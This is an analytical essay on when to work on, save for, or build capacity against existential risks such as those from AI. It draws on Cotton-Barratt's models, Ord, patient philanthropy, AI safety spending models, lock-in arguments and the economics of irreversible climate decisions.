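The estimates varied widely, and Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might turn a clear preference for early AI into a clear preference for late AI. He did not report the calculations that follow, but they use only his figures.

With the lowest estimate of every quantity, the first model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which favours late AI by about eight to one. With the highest estimates, it gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or about 150, which favours early AI. The growth model gives 0.17 and 17. Probably no one held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, so these ranges exaggerate the disagreement.

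Changing one estimate at a time is more informative. With the lowest estimate of relative likelihood and the other estimates at their medians, the first model still gives 2.6. With the lowest estimate of relevance, it gives 1.1. Only the lowest estimate of the work ratio, 1.4, reverses the result by itself, reducing it to about 0.46. With the median likelihood, 19 of the 25 combinations of relevance and work-ratio estimates favour early AI. Five of the other six use the work ratio of 1.4.

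So it matters a good deal whether 1.4 is a reasonable guess. It would be if people do most of their work on a danger in the last few years before it arrives. Early AI and late AI would then each get a final burst of work, and the decades before late AI's burst would add little to its total. Such a burst seems likely when the warning signs are clear, but less likely when a danger arrives suddenly. The first-mover argument is therefore strongest for early dangers that will give little warning.

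The assumption of logarithmic returns is just as important, and Cotton-Barratt says in his appendix that it was "doing quite a bit of work". One can test it by letting the value of an extra unit fall in proportion to r raised to the power −a. Logarithmic returns correspond to an a of 1. If a is 0, returns do not diminish at all. With his median estimates, the first model becomes

v(S)/v(L) = 0.33 × 10^a.

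When a is 0, the ratio is 0.33, the same as when only short-sightedness and likelihood are considered. It rises to 3.3 when a is 1 and to about 10 when a is 1.5. The two problems tie when a is about 0.48.

Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern for young fields corresponds to an a of 0.5, almost exactly the value at which the two problems tie. If progress in AI safety follows that pattern, the median estimates give no reason to prefer either problem. Perhaps more plausibly, the field will still be young when early AI arrives but mature by the time late AI does. Returns would then diminish slowly at first and faster afterwards, and the result would lie between 1 and 3.3.

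Returns can also increase, at least for a while. A research group may achieve little until it has enough members to check one another's work, and half a treaty is usually worth much less than half as much as a whole one. With increasing returns, a is negative and an extra year of work achieves more when it joins a larger effort, so being outnumbered by later workers becomes an advantage. If a were −0.5, late AI would be the better target by nearly ten to one.

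This could happen with a type of problem described by the Global Priorities Project, in which the solution has an unknown part, such as an invention, and a predictable part, such as manufacturing and installing it. Suppose that the predictable part alone takes 1,000 years of work, and that a near danger will have received only 800 by the time it arrives. Ten more years of work would then achieve nothing, however few people are working on the problem. A researcher following the first-mover argument would look for the danger that has received the least work, and in a case like this she would find one that is already hopeless. Before relying on the argument, she needs some reason to think that the people who can act in time could plausibly succeed.

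### How much more work on early risks the argument supports

Cotton-Barratt was most confident that work on early AI and work on late AI have roughly similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in either can therefore be better than a typical opportunity in the other. He thought that his models only weakly supported giving more attention to early AI.

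Cotton-Barratt had another reason, independent of the models, to suspect that people were neglecting early AI. Someone might reasonably put the chance of AI arriving soon at one per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the chance will usually seem in hindsight to have been close to zero, and anyone who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their time. It is hard to ask a person to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. People also like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them towards early AI, but he guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger.

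When a reader asked what work on early AI would involve, he gave examples in the comments under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post announcing his report. Researchers could study the designs most likely to lead to AI, develop ways to contain an AI system, or assemble good data on human values in case an AI could easily learn from them. He accepted that all of this might prove useless. Under the first model it can still be a good bet, because the model already accounts for the low relevance of such work.

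Cotton-Barratt does not spell this out, but the models also imply that, with logarithmic returns, the advantage of early AI is inversely proportional to the total work expected on it. On the median figures, the advantage would disappear if that total were about 3.3 times what his colleagues had assumed and the total for late AI stayed the same. People who act on a first-mover argument from 2015 can therefore make it obsolete.

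Ord suspects that something like this has happened. In *Broad Timelines*, he agrees that plans should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because humanity will be least prepared then. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more of this hedging. But he thinks that professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging heavily, and may have begun to bet on early arrival instead. He is unsure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

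A newer objection is that the models treat every averted catastrophe as equally valuable. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds a term for how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI. Its authors guess that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power.

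A correction of that size would reduce Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5, a small change compared with the disagreement over the other terms. According to the note, the same exercise on another day might have put the earlier date ahead.

The note's distinction between people and money matters more for the first-mover argument. Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected, and thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably achieve most by preparing for them. It doubts that funders do. A large sum is hard to spend well in two years because there is no time to train researchers or start organisations, so a grant may not buy much of the scarce early labour the argument depends on.

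### Leaving later risks to later people

Another argument for a similar conclusion starts from doubts about whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of their actions. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, illustrates the difficulty with safer seat belts. They save lives, which seems clearly good, but the people they save will eat meat, which means more suffering for farm animals. More driving means more car parks, and so fewer wild animals living short and painful lives on that land. It also means more greenhouse gases and perhaps more political instability. Each additional effect may reverse the verdict on seat belts, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding effects.

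Tomasik suggests leaving the hard questions to future generations, who will be better equipped to answer them, an approach he calls "punting to the future". He argues that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have failed to pick the issue that would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, careful reflection and institutions for compromise would help whatever happened. He therefore recommends general efforts like these and does not single out near-term existential risks.

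A commenter under *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* used the same idea to argue more specifically that the present generation should reduce only the risks that it alone can influence and leave the rest to its successors. The commenter added that each later generation should probably do the same. Later people can correct many of our mistakes and answer many questions we can't, but only if they exist, so preventing an early extinction is the one task we can't leave to them.

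This version does not depend on diminishing returns, and its rule is much simpler than Cotton-Barratt's. He would divide effort according to probability, relevance and the amount of work already expected, so a late risk that everyone neglected could still deserve attention. Under the commenter's rule, no effort goes to late risks as long as later people could deal with them.

The rule is too simple in one respect, because few risks belong wholly to one generation. Nuclear war could happen this year or in sixty years. Only people alive now can lower the chance that it happens this year, but a disarmament treaty signed now might also lower the chance that it happens in sixty years. Applying the rule to the early part of the risk and treating any later benefit as a bonus would still favour a treaty that does most of its good in the next decade over one that takes thirty years to have any effect,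 even if the slower treaty would save more lives overall.

Tomasik sees a more basic danger in leaving problems to later generations, which is that they may not share our values, even though he expects them to be intelligent. If their values change at random, leaving our problems to them could be worse than making a clumsy attempt ourselves. This worry is smaller for extinction than for most causes, since people with very different values can usually agree that they do not want to die.

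The essayist replied to the commenter that this reasoning favours investing over work on early risks. If reducing long-term risk does more good per dollar, but nobody yet knows how to do it, one should save the money until somebody finds out. The commenter answered that without enough work on early risks, there may be no later generations to spend it.

That answer is a weaker objection to saving than it sounds. Another commenter on the same page cites Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice*, of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. If we treat that as a one-in-six chance that nobody will be left to spend the money, a fund has to grow by only a fifth to make up for it, which takes just over six years at a real return of three per cent. The possibility of extinction is a reason to expect less from savings, but showing that spending now is better requires comparing what a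 dollar does against early risks today with what the larger sum could do against later ones.

But the reply about investing depends on the assumption that long-term work is more cost-effective than near-term work. Someone who accepts Cotton-Barratt's first model and its median figures has no reason to believe this about direct work, at least before counting the returns on the investment. The reply also applies only to money, since a researcher cannot save her working years for later.

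## The view that present effort should build capacity for later

A person can fully accept the short-sightedness argument without turning to near-term risks. If nobody can yet target a distant danger well, she can build up resources for others to direct later. Savings are the obvious example, but Ord also meant resources other than money.

### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

Ord names three uses of labour that become more valuable the earlier they happen.

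Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading the wrong way and, if so, correcting it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who could work on many. More people finish the wrong training each year the mistake continues, so correcting it in the second year prevents more wasted training than correcting it in the twentieth. Ord counts his own essay as course setting.

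Self-improvement covers changes that make a person or organisation permanently more capable and need little upkeep. Someone who plans to take a degree should usually do so early in her career, because she will then have longer to use it. Ord also includes political influence and better time management. He thinks a particularly important form of self-improvement for an organisation is lowering the risk that it, or the movement around it, collapses.

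Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. The simplest way is to earn money and invest it. Ord expects a real return of a few per cent, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. That is a little optimistic, because researchers' pay tends to rise too. At a real return of 3 per cent, money doubles in about 23 years, but if pay rises by 1.5 per cent a year, the labour it can buy takes about 47 years to double.

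A movement can grow much faster, since new members recruit others. Ord thought that a movement might grow by more than ten per cent a year until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest. From this he guessed that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later labour. A hundredfold return takes about 25 years of growth at 20 per cent a year, or 33 years at 15 per cent. Ord expected roughly that long to pass before most of the risk from AI, so his guess requires rapid growth for the whole period, even though he expected a plateau. He also warned that a movement growing as fast as it can may change its core values or become more likely to collapse.

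The first-mover argument raises a further difficulty because most of the hundred hours come late. If one hour grows steadily into a hundred over thirty years, it grows into fewer than five in the first ten. That is still a good return if the danger is ten years away, but only if the members stop recruiting in time to do the research. A movement that expected to have thirty years but had only ten would have many recruits, few of them trained, and hardly any safeguards.

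Ord also guesses that labour spent on growth or course setting now could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He does not make clear whether this guess uses the same baseline as his guess of less than a tenth for specific research. If it does, an hour spent on growth is worth about a hundred hours of immediate research, and the ratio would still be about eleven to one if each guess were too favourable to growth by a factor of three. He does not derive the tenfold figure either, or explain why a hundred hours of labour should be worth only ten times as much. One possible reason is that many of those hours would go into recruiting still more people.

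Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from helping with movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, and finally to doing specialist technical work.

### How well different resources keep their value

Saved money can be spent on whichever risks turn out to matter, so short-sightedness does little to reduce its value. It even becomes more useful as research tools improve, although the same improvements make early research look wasteful. Skills are less flexible. A researcher trained in statistics can move to another problem fairly easily, but one who has spent ten years on a single AI system design may have to start again.

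Ord lists political influence among the flexible resources, but some influence fades quickly. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a model by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer of how fast funders should spend on AI safety. For the model, Cook guessed that influence over AI developers would lose half its value in 2.8 years, because other developers might overtake the ones that funders had influenced, while research would take about 23 years to lose half. Ord's argument would suggest the reverse. Cook says he thought about some of his inputs for only five minutes, so the figures carry little weight. But his reason for expecting influence to fade is a good one, since contacts at one company are almost as specific a bet as research on one design.

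### Saving money for better opportunities

Patient philanthropy means investing money now and giving it away much later, when better opportunities exist or donors know more about them. Its best-known advocate is Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, suggest that a whole society could build capacity for later through a sovereign wealth fund with a mission to benefit the far future. The fund would pay out whenever an action was expected to do enough good. They admit that a future government might misuse the money, but think that a constitution could partly protect the mission and that compound returns would make up for the remaining risk.

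They propose the fund in reply to the objection that nobody can predictably improve the far future. Even if no present project could do so, a worthwhile one might appear later, and the fund could then pay for it. They make a similar case for research into which projects work, provided that later donors and governments pay attention to the results. Such research is close to Ord's course setting. Neither reply shows that saving is better than the best direct work available now. In the same paper, they argue that detecting asteroids, preparing for pandemics and making AI safer are already good ways to spend money.

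Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) describe a private version in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, in which a foundation holds money until a good opportunity to shape the long-term future arises. They say one such opportunity would be the period before advanced AI is in wide use. So even a patient philanthropist should be spending if they think that period has begun.

The objection that a fund's beneficiaries could invest the money themselves is a serious one against saving on behalf of the poor, but it has less force for existential risk. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of a donor who gives ten billion dollars to poor people today. If they invest it at 7 per cent, they and their heirs will have 8.68 trillion dollars by 2126. But most of the people whom a safeguard against existential risk would protect in eighty years have not been born, so nobody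 can give them the money now.

### The condition for waiting

For money aimed at a given danger, waiting another year is worthwhile if

growth in resources + growth in knowledge > losses from catastrophe + value drift + expropriation + vanishing opportunities,

where every term is a yearly rate. Growth in knowledge is the rate at which better information increases what a given sum can achieve. Value drift is the tendency of a fund's later managers to want something other than what its founders wanted. Opportunities vanish when, for example, a government that would have signed a treaty loses office. They can also vanish for happier reasons. In its introduction to an interview with Trammell, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* mentions the possibility that future people will be so rich, or will have solved so many problems,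 that the money can do little for them.

Expropriation includes laws that force a fund to spend. In 2021, US senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside for later gifts to charity. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2024) calculates that such a rule can be almost as bad for an unusually patient funder as losing everything, if less patient funders control most of the money for the same cause.

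The historical record of very old charities is discouraging but hard to interpret. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* quotes a defence of patient philanthropy that addresses the disappearance of a great many Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs. According to the defence, a single conquest can destroy thousands of endowments together, so their failures are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. If such a wave of expropriation has a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, an endowment has only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The critic who quotes the defence thinks that no legal structure can keep a charity accumulating wealth for centuries. But at the same rate, an endowment meant for a danger eighty years away would have a 67 per cent chance of surviving until then.

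The terms for knowledge and opportunities are the least certain. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Anyone who applies the condition to existential risk therefore has to guess how that cost will change.

A hypothetical donor can spend money now or save it for seventy years and then spend it on the distant danger in the earlier example, ten years before the danger arrives. The danger's relevance factor was 0.18, leaving out work that others would have done anyway. If the factor rises steadily to 1 over eighty years, it reaches about 0.9 in the seventieth year, which is equivalent to growth of 2.3 per cent a year. The other rates below are invented for illustration.

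| Yearly gain | Rate | Yearly loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment return, after rises in pay | 3.0% | Catastrophe | 0.2% |
| Better knowledge | 2.3% | Value drift | 1.0% |
| | | Expropriation | 0.5% |
| | | Vanishing opportunities | 1.0% |
| **Total** | **5.3%** | **Total** | **2.7%** |

The gains exceed the losses by 2.6 percentage points a year. Over seventy years, this makes a saved dollar worth about six times as much as a dollar spent on the distant danger today, so the donor should not fund direct work on that danger now.

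If the two dangers are equally likely, she still does better to spend on the near one now than to save. Compared with a dollar spent now on the distant danger, a dollar spent now on the near one is worth about eighteen times as much and a dollar saved is worth six times as much. Spending on the near danger is therefore worth about three times as much as saving. Saving would be better only if the gains exceeded the losses by more than 4.1 percentage points a year, or if the near danger were less than about a third as likely as the distant one.

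The condition leaves this out because it compares two dates for work on the same danger. It includes the chance that an early catastrophe will destroy the fund, which is only 0.2 per cent a year in this example, but not the chance that spending now would prevent that catastrophe. The first-mover reply to patient philanthropy rests on this omission, and it remains strong even when the yearly risk to the fund is small.

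On the same assumptions, the donor should also hold back money intended for the near danger. That danger's relevance factor would rise from 0.52 to about 0.95 in nine years, so a dollar saved until then would be worth nearly twice as much. A real donor should hesitate to do this, because she does not know the date and a large sum spent in the final year would buy little. She needs a yearly spending schedule that accounts for such difficulties.

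### How fast to spend

Trammell begins with the textbook case of one spender with a fixed budget. Let r be the real return on investments, δ the yearly rate at which the spender discounts later benefits, and γ a measure of how quickly returns diminish when more money goes out in a single year. The best plan is to spend a constant share of the remaining budget each year,

s = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ.

Trammell's δ represents impatience, but a patient funder can use it for the annual chance that something will make all later spending futile. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic (γ = 1), the share of the fund to spend each year, s, equals δ. A funder who puts that chance at 2 per cent should then spend 2 per cent of the fund each year, whatever return the fund earns.

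With other values of γ, the investment return matters a great deal. If r is 5 per cent and δ is 2 per cent, a γ of 2 gives a spending rate of 3.5 per cent. With a γ of 0.5, which corresponds to square-root returns, there is no best plan, because spending more slowly is always better but never spending is worst. How quickly returns diminish could therefore decide this question, as it could decide between early and late AI in Cotton-Barratt's model. His model, however, concerned all the work done on a problem, while this one concerns a single year's spending.

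Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers how a patient funder's schedule affects what other funders spend. In the simplest version of his model of this, two funders support the same cause and one is slightly more patient. The impatient funder spends her whole budget before the patient one spends anything. Trammell calls her position a "first-mover advantage" because she can spend quickly, knowing that the patient funder will pay for what comes later.

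The wait before spending can be long. In the online discussion *The case for ignoring the world's current…*, Trammell considered a perfectly patient donor whose narrow cause has one other funder, equally wealthy but with ordinary impatience. He thought the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggested waiting something like a thousand years, though he added that such a fund would probably not survive that long.

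This result supports leaving near-term risks to impatient donors only if patient donors have good reason to believe that the impatient ones will deal with those risks. In Trammell's model, each year's spending produces a benefit in that year, and a lack of spending in one year does not stop later spending from doing good. An early extinction would, and patient donors care more about those later years than impatient donors do.

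### A model of spending on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer's model does include a deadline. In it, one funder controls all the money for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence accumulate, but both lose value over time. Doubling a year's research budget increases the research it produces by only 23 per cent, so spending everything at once is wasteful.

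Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and preparedness determines the chance that AGI goes well. That relationship is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount of 2 per cent a year, mainly for other catastrophes. A dollar still in the bank when AGI arrives adds nothing to this total, apart from whatever a final burst of spending can achieve. The model therefore counts capacity that comes too late as worthless.

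For a starting fund of four billion dollars, Cook and Corlouer obtained the following average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as percentages of the fund per year. The columns give the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent a year, less than the optimal rate in any of the model's nine cases. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent if the median date for AGI was 2030, and 15 per cent better if it was 2040. For a hard problem with a median date of 2050, the gain was less than 2 per cent. Spending too slowly therefore mattered mainly if AGI was likely to come soon.

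A harder problem called for faster spending if AGI was likely to arrive early, but more saving if it was likely to arrive late. Saving was better in the late case apparently because a small effort would stay on the flat early part of the curve, while a larger fund might eventually reach the steep part.

Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a schedule that worked well across the results. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used another model and recommended spending no more than 5 per cent a year even if AGI was likely to come early, though its author warned that the model was wrong. Earlier arrival of AGI favoured faster spending in both models, but the size of the effect differed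 widely.

Some of the inputs were soon out of date. Cook assumed that the money would initially grow by 20 per cent a year, based on the growth of effective altruist funding since 2015. He estimated that funding at 32.3 billion dollars, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model was published. With slower growth, the model recommended spending a smaller share each year, though still more than funders were spending. Slower growth makes saving less attractive, but it also leaves the funder with less to spend in later years, which is a reason to save more. The collapse also shows that a movement can lose much of its capital without any catastrophe for humanity.

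Two of the model's other assumptions bear on the disagreement between Ord and the first-mover argument. Cook guessed that only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050, a range that includes Ord's tenth. But the model used a slower rate of decay for research as a whole, which leaves about 43 per cent of its value after 28 years. This makes early research look better than Ord would expect. The model also leaves out research that other people fund, which its authors considered its biggest weakness. They suggested a higher discount rate as a rough correction, which would favour faster spending because later spending matters less if others will have solved the problem by then. The first-mover argument uses the same reasoning.

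The high spending rates are an argument against leaving money in the bank, but they don't conflict with Ord's advice. Much of the spending would count as capacity building, since research spending in this model includes training researchers and influence spending can include building a community.

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to Ord's question. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use them up on direct work whose benefits fade within a few years. If the median date for AGI was 2040 or 2050, the best plan used no more than about 3 per cent of the stock a year at first, compared with 5 to 10 per cent if it was 2030. Most of the direct work came around the time AGI was most likely to arrive, much as Ord had recommended.

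That result depends on treating AGI as very unlikely in the first few years, with a probability that starts at zero and rises slowly. Cook and Corlouer noted that giving those years more weight would increase the initial rate. A last-minute effort could not make up for a slow start. Cook guessed that doubling spending in the final months before AGI would increase the research it produced by less than 4 per cent.

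Direct work on a danger expected soon keeps some of its value if the danger comes late, as Forethought also observes, but training recruits has no comparable value if the danger arrives before they finish.

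## The view that some distant risks need work now

Saving money, training recruits and leaving distant dangers to later generations make sense only if people will still have time to deal with a danger when it comes near. Sometimes they won't, because work on a danger eighty years away may be useful only if it begins within the next five years.

A distant risk can need work now for any of three reasons. The remedy may take many steps that have to be done in order. The cause of the danger may build up over decades, or be impossible to undo. Or people may lock in institutions or values for a very long time through choices they make long before any harm appears.

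Someone can accept the first-mover argument entirely and still think some distant risks need work now, because the date of a risk is only a rough guide to whether later people will be able to act on it.

### Steps that have to come one after another

Ord calls the number of such steps serial depth. His example is a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next. He thinks research may sometimes work the same way. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new, deep research, it could be worth starting early, because people who all join at the end will get in one another's way.

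Suppose that a safeguard takes 1,000 person-years of work, including eight stages that must be done in order and take at least five years each. If the order didn't matter, a hundred people could finish in ten years. Because it does, the work takes at least forty years, even with a thousand people. Cotton-Barratt's models leave this out because they add up years of work without regard to order, so they count 1,000 person-years the same whether people do the work in the final decade or over forty years.

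The same example shows the limits of the argument. If the danger is certain to arrive in eighty years, nobody needs to begin for another forty. Serial depth is a reason to start now only if the chain is about as long as the time left, or if the danger might come early. In the second case, starting today would complete the safeguard in year 40, and starting in ten years would complete it in year 50. The delay therefore matters only if the danger arrives between those two dates. If the chance of that is 3 per cent, the delay adds 3 percentage points to the chance that the danger arrives before the safeguard is ready.

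Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in his essay. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh the benefit of starting early against the danger of working on the wrong problem. Anyone who cites serial depth as a reason to start eighty years ahead should be able to name the steps and explain why they would take so long.

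### Causes that build up or cannot be undone

There is a clearer reason to begin early when the cause of a risk accumulates. Suppose a pollutant becomes catastrophic at 100 units and people add 12.5 units each decade, so the catastrophe is eighty years away. If they halve their emissions now, they postpone it by another eighty years. If they wait until year 60, they will understand the danger better, but they will already have added 75 units, and the same cut will postpone the catastrophe by only twenty years.

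Some actions create risks that people cannot reduce later. For example, if someone releases an organism that spreads by itself, it may be impossible to recall. In that case, work on the risk is useful only before the release, even if the harm takes a century to appear.

### Choices that last

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi describe the third mechanism in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They use the term "lock-in" to mean a civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction.

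They see two main ways it could happen. First, rulers could give artificial general intelligence the task of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human enforcers, who die and change their minds, a digital system can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its present goals against an earlier version. Second, groups could divide up space. The distances between stars make it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker, in which case the first division could last indefinitely.

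Earlier events could decide who is in control at that point. In one of their examples, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses them to find ways to stay for another twenty. If artificial general intelligence arrives in those twenty years, the dictator can use it to make the regime permanent. By then, there may be nobody who can stop the dictator, even if people could have done so in the first decade.

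A global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever escape would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. But MacAskill and Assadi also care about milder lock-ins, and their paper argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good impartially should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

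(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means the action is taken, and 0 means it is not. In their example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from terrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If K₀ is 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so founding the government does more harm than good.

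One objection is that any outcome short of extinction will eventually fade, as past empires did. MacAskill and Assadi reply that no past empire had enforcers that could copy themselves. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison with past empires, but it depends on technology nobody has built and on guesses about warfare between stars.

The short-sightedness argument also applies here. Few people could say with confidence what legal rights digital minds should have in 2200. MacAskill and Assadi propose both improving lock-ins and postponing them, and our ignorance is a reason to prefer postponing them. They suggest, for example, that major treaties should expire unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources in space. These measures need work now, but they leave the hard questions to people who will know more.

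They also suggest delaying artificial general intelligence, which is harder to judge. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would lower the risk.

### When waiting is better

A simple rule weighs the advantage of better information against the chance of losing the opportunity. Suppose that a year of work on a distant danger has a relevance factor of 0.2 now and would have one of 0.8 in sixty years. Waiting makes the work four times as valuable, but only if the opportunity is still open then and somebody uses it. If q is the chance of both, waiting is better when

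q × 0.8 > 0.2,

which means that q has to be above 25 per cent. For other figures, the threshold is the relevance of work now divided by the relevance of work later.

Because q is the product of two chances, it can be below the 25 per cent threshold even when both chances are well above it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the opportunity will still be open and a 40 per cent chance that somebody will then use it, q is 24 per cent and working now is slightly better. Even if somebody is certain to use it, a 2.3 per cent chance each year that the opportunity closes brings q down to 25 per cent over sixty years. The threshold is lower for money, which can grow. If savings will buy twice as much work in sixty years, waiting is better whenever q is above 12.5 per cent.

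The second probability matters because later people may be able to act but choose not to. Tol (1997), in *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty*, considered policy-makers who want to limit the total greenhouse gases emitted over a long period. He found that they should cut emissions more themselves if their successors might be less ambitious.

People can also easily misjudge q by including cases in which the danger is harmless. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be serious or harmless. The chance that people can still stop it in sixty years is 20 per cent if it is serious, because its cause is building up fast, and 80 per cent if it is harmless. Work on a harmless danger achieves nothing, whether it is done now or later, so the relevant figure is 20 per cent and the work should start now. Using the average of 50 per cent would wrongly favour waiting.

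### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about how much environmental damage an activity will do can itself be a reason to restrict the activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument using a choice about a piece of land over two periods. The owner can develop the land now or later but can never reverse the development, and learns at the start of the second period what the land is worth in each use.

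Suppose that the land is a forest. In the second period it will be worth 60 if the owner has cleared it for farming. If it is still forest it will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. These figures are invented for illustration. A decision to clear it is worth 60, and a decision to preserve it for ever is worth 50 on average. An owner who waits will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 100 and clear it if not, which is worth 80 on average. The gain from waiting is

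E[max(D, V)] − max(D, E[V]) = 80 − 60 = 20,

where D is the value of cleared land, V is the unknown value of the forest and E means the average over what V might be. The owner should wait unless a harvest in the first period would be worth at least 20 more than the forest in that period. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and it can never be negative.

This argument favours keeping options open, which does not always mean delay. Leaving a forest alone preserves the choice of whether to clear it later, whereas continuing to emit a pollutant gradually removes the option of a clean atmosphere. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that people can reverse neither their spending on cutting emissions nor the warming itself. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the resulting conflict. The prospect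 of learning more favours whichever course is easier to reverse, so people may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless.

Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whatever the decision-maker chose. That assumption is reasonable for facts that other people will discover anyway, but not for facts that only research on the danger itself can supply.

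It is less clear how much these effects matter in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Someone deciding when to work on an existential risk may likewise learn more from a better estimate of its likelihood than from a more refined theory of when to wait.

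### The dispute over when to cut emissions

In the 1990s, climate researchers argued in detail about when to cut emissions. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, designed new paths to a stable concentration of carbon dioxide that took into account the world's heavy dependence on fossil fuels. Many readers took their results to support modest cuts at first and larger ones later. The case for delay was that scrapping a power station before it wears out is wasteful, later technology will make cuts cheaper, and later costs count for less at a positive discount rate.

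Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, replied that existing models underestimated how slowly energy systems change. In their own model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²,

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the increase in that share since the year before, and D is the time the energy system typically takes to change. The second term makes a hurried transition expensive. Earlier models behaved as if D were about 20 years. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought that 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because buildings, roads and cities last so long. They also cited evidence that new energy sources had taken about fifty years to grow from 1 per cent to half of their eventual potential, a far longer lead time than any that Ord found in business.

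They calculated the cheapest way to stay below various ceilings on carbon dioxide concentration, in parts per million (ppm). The ranges below cover D values of 20 and 50 years and discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent. The cuts are relative to emissions without climate policy.

| Ceiling | Cut in 2020 on the cheapest path | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
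| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, unknown until 2020 | 9–14% | not given |

If everyone knew that the ceiling was 550 ppm, the two sides would have little to disagree about, since a delay of two decades would add at most a tenth to the cost. They disagreed because the ceiling was unknown. When ceilings of 450, 550 and 650 ppm were equally likely, the best cut for 2020 was two to three times as large as when people knew that the ceiling was 550, even though the average was the same. The best cut was larger because rushing towards 450 after a late start would cost more than having cut too much for a ceiling of 650.

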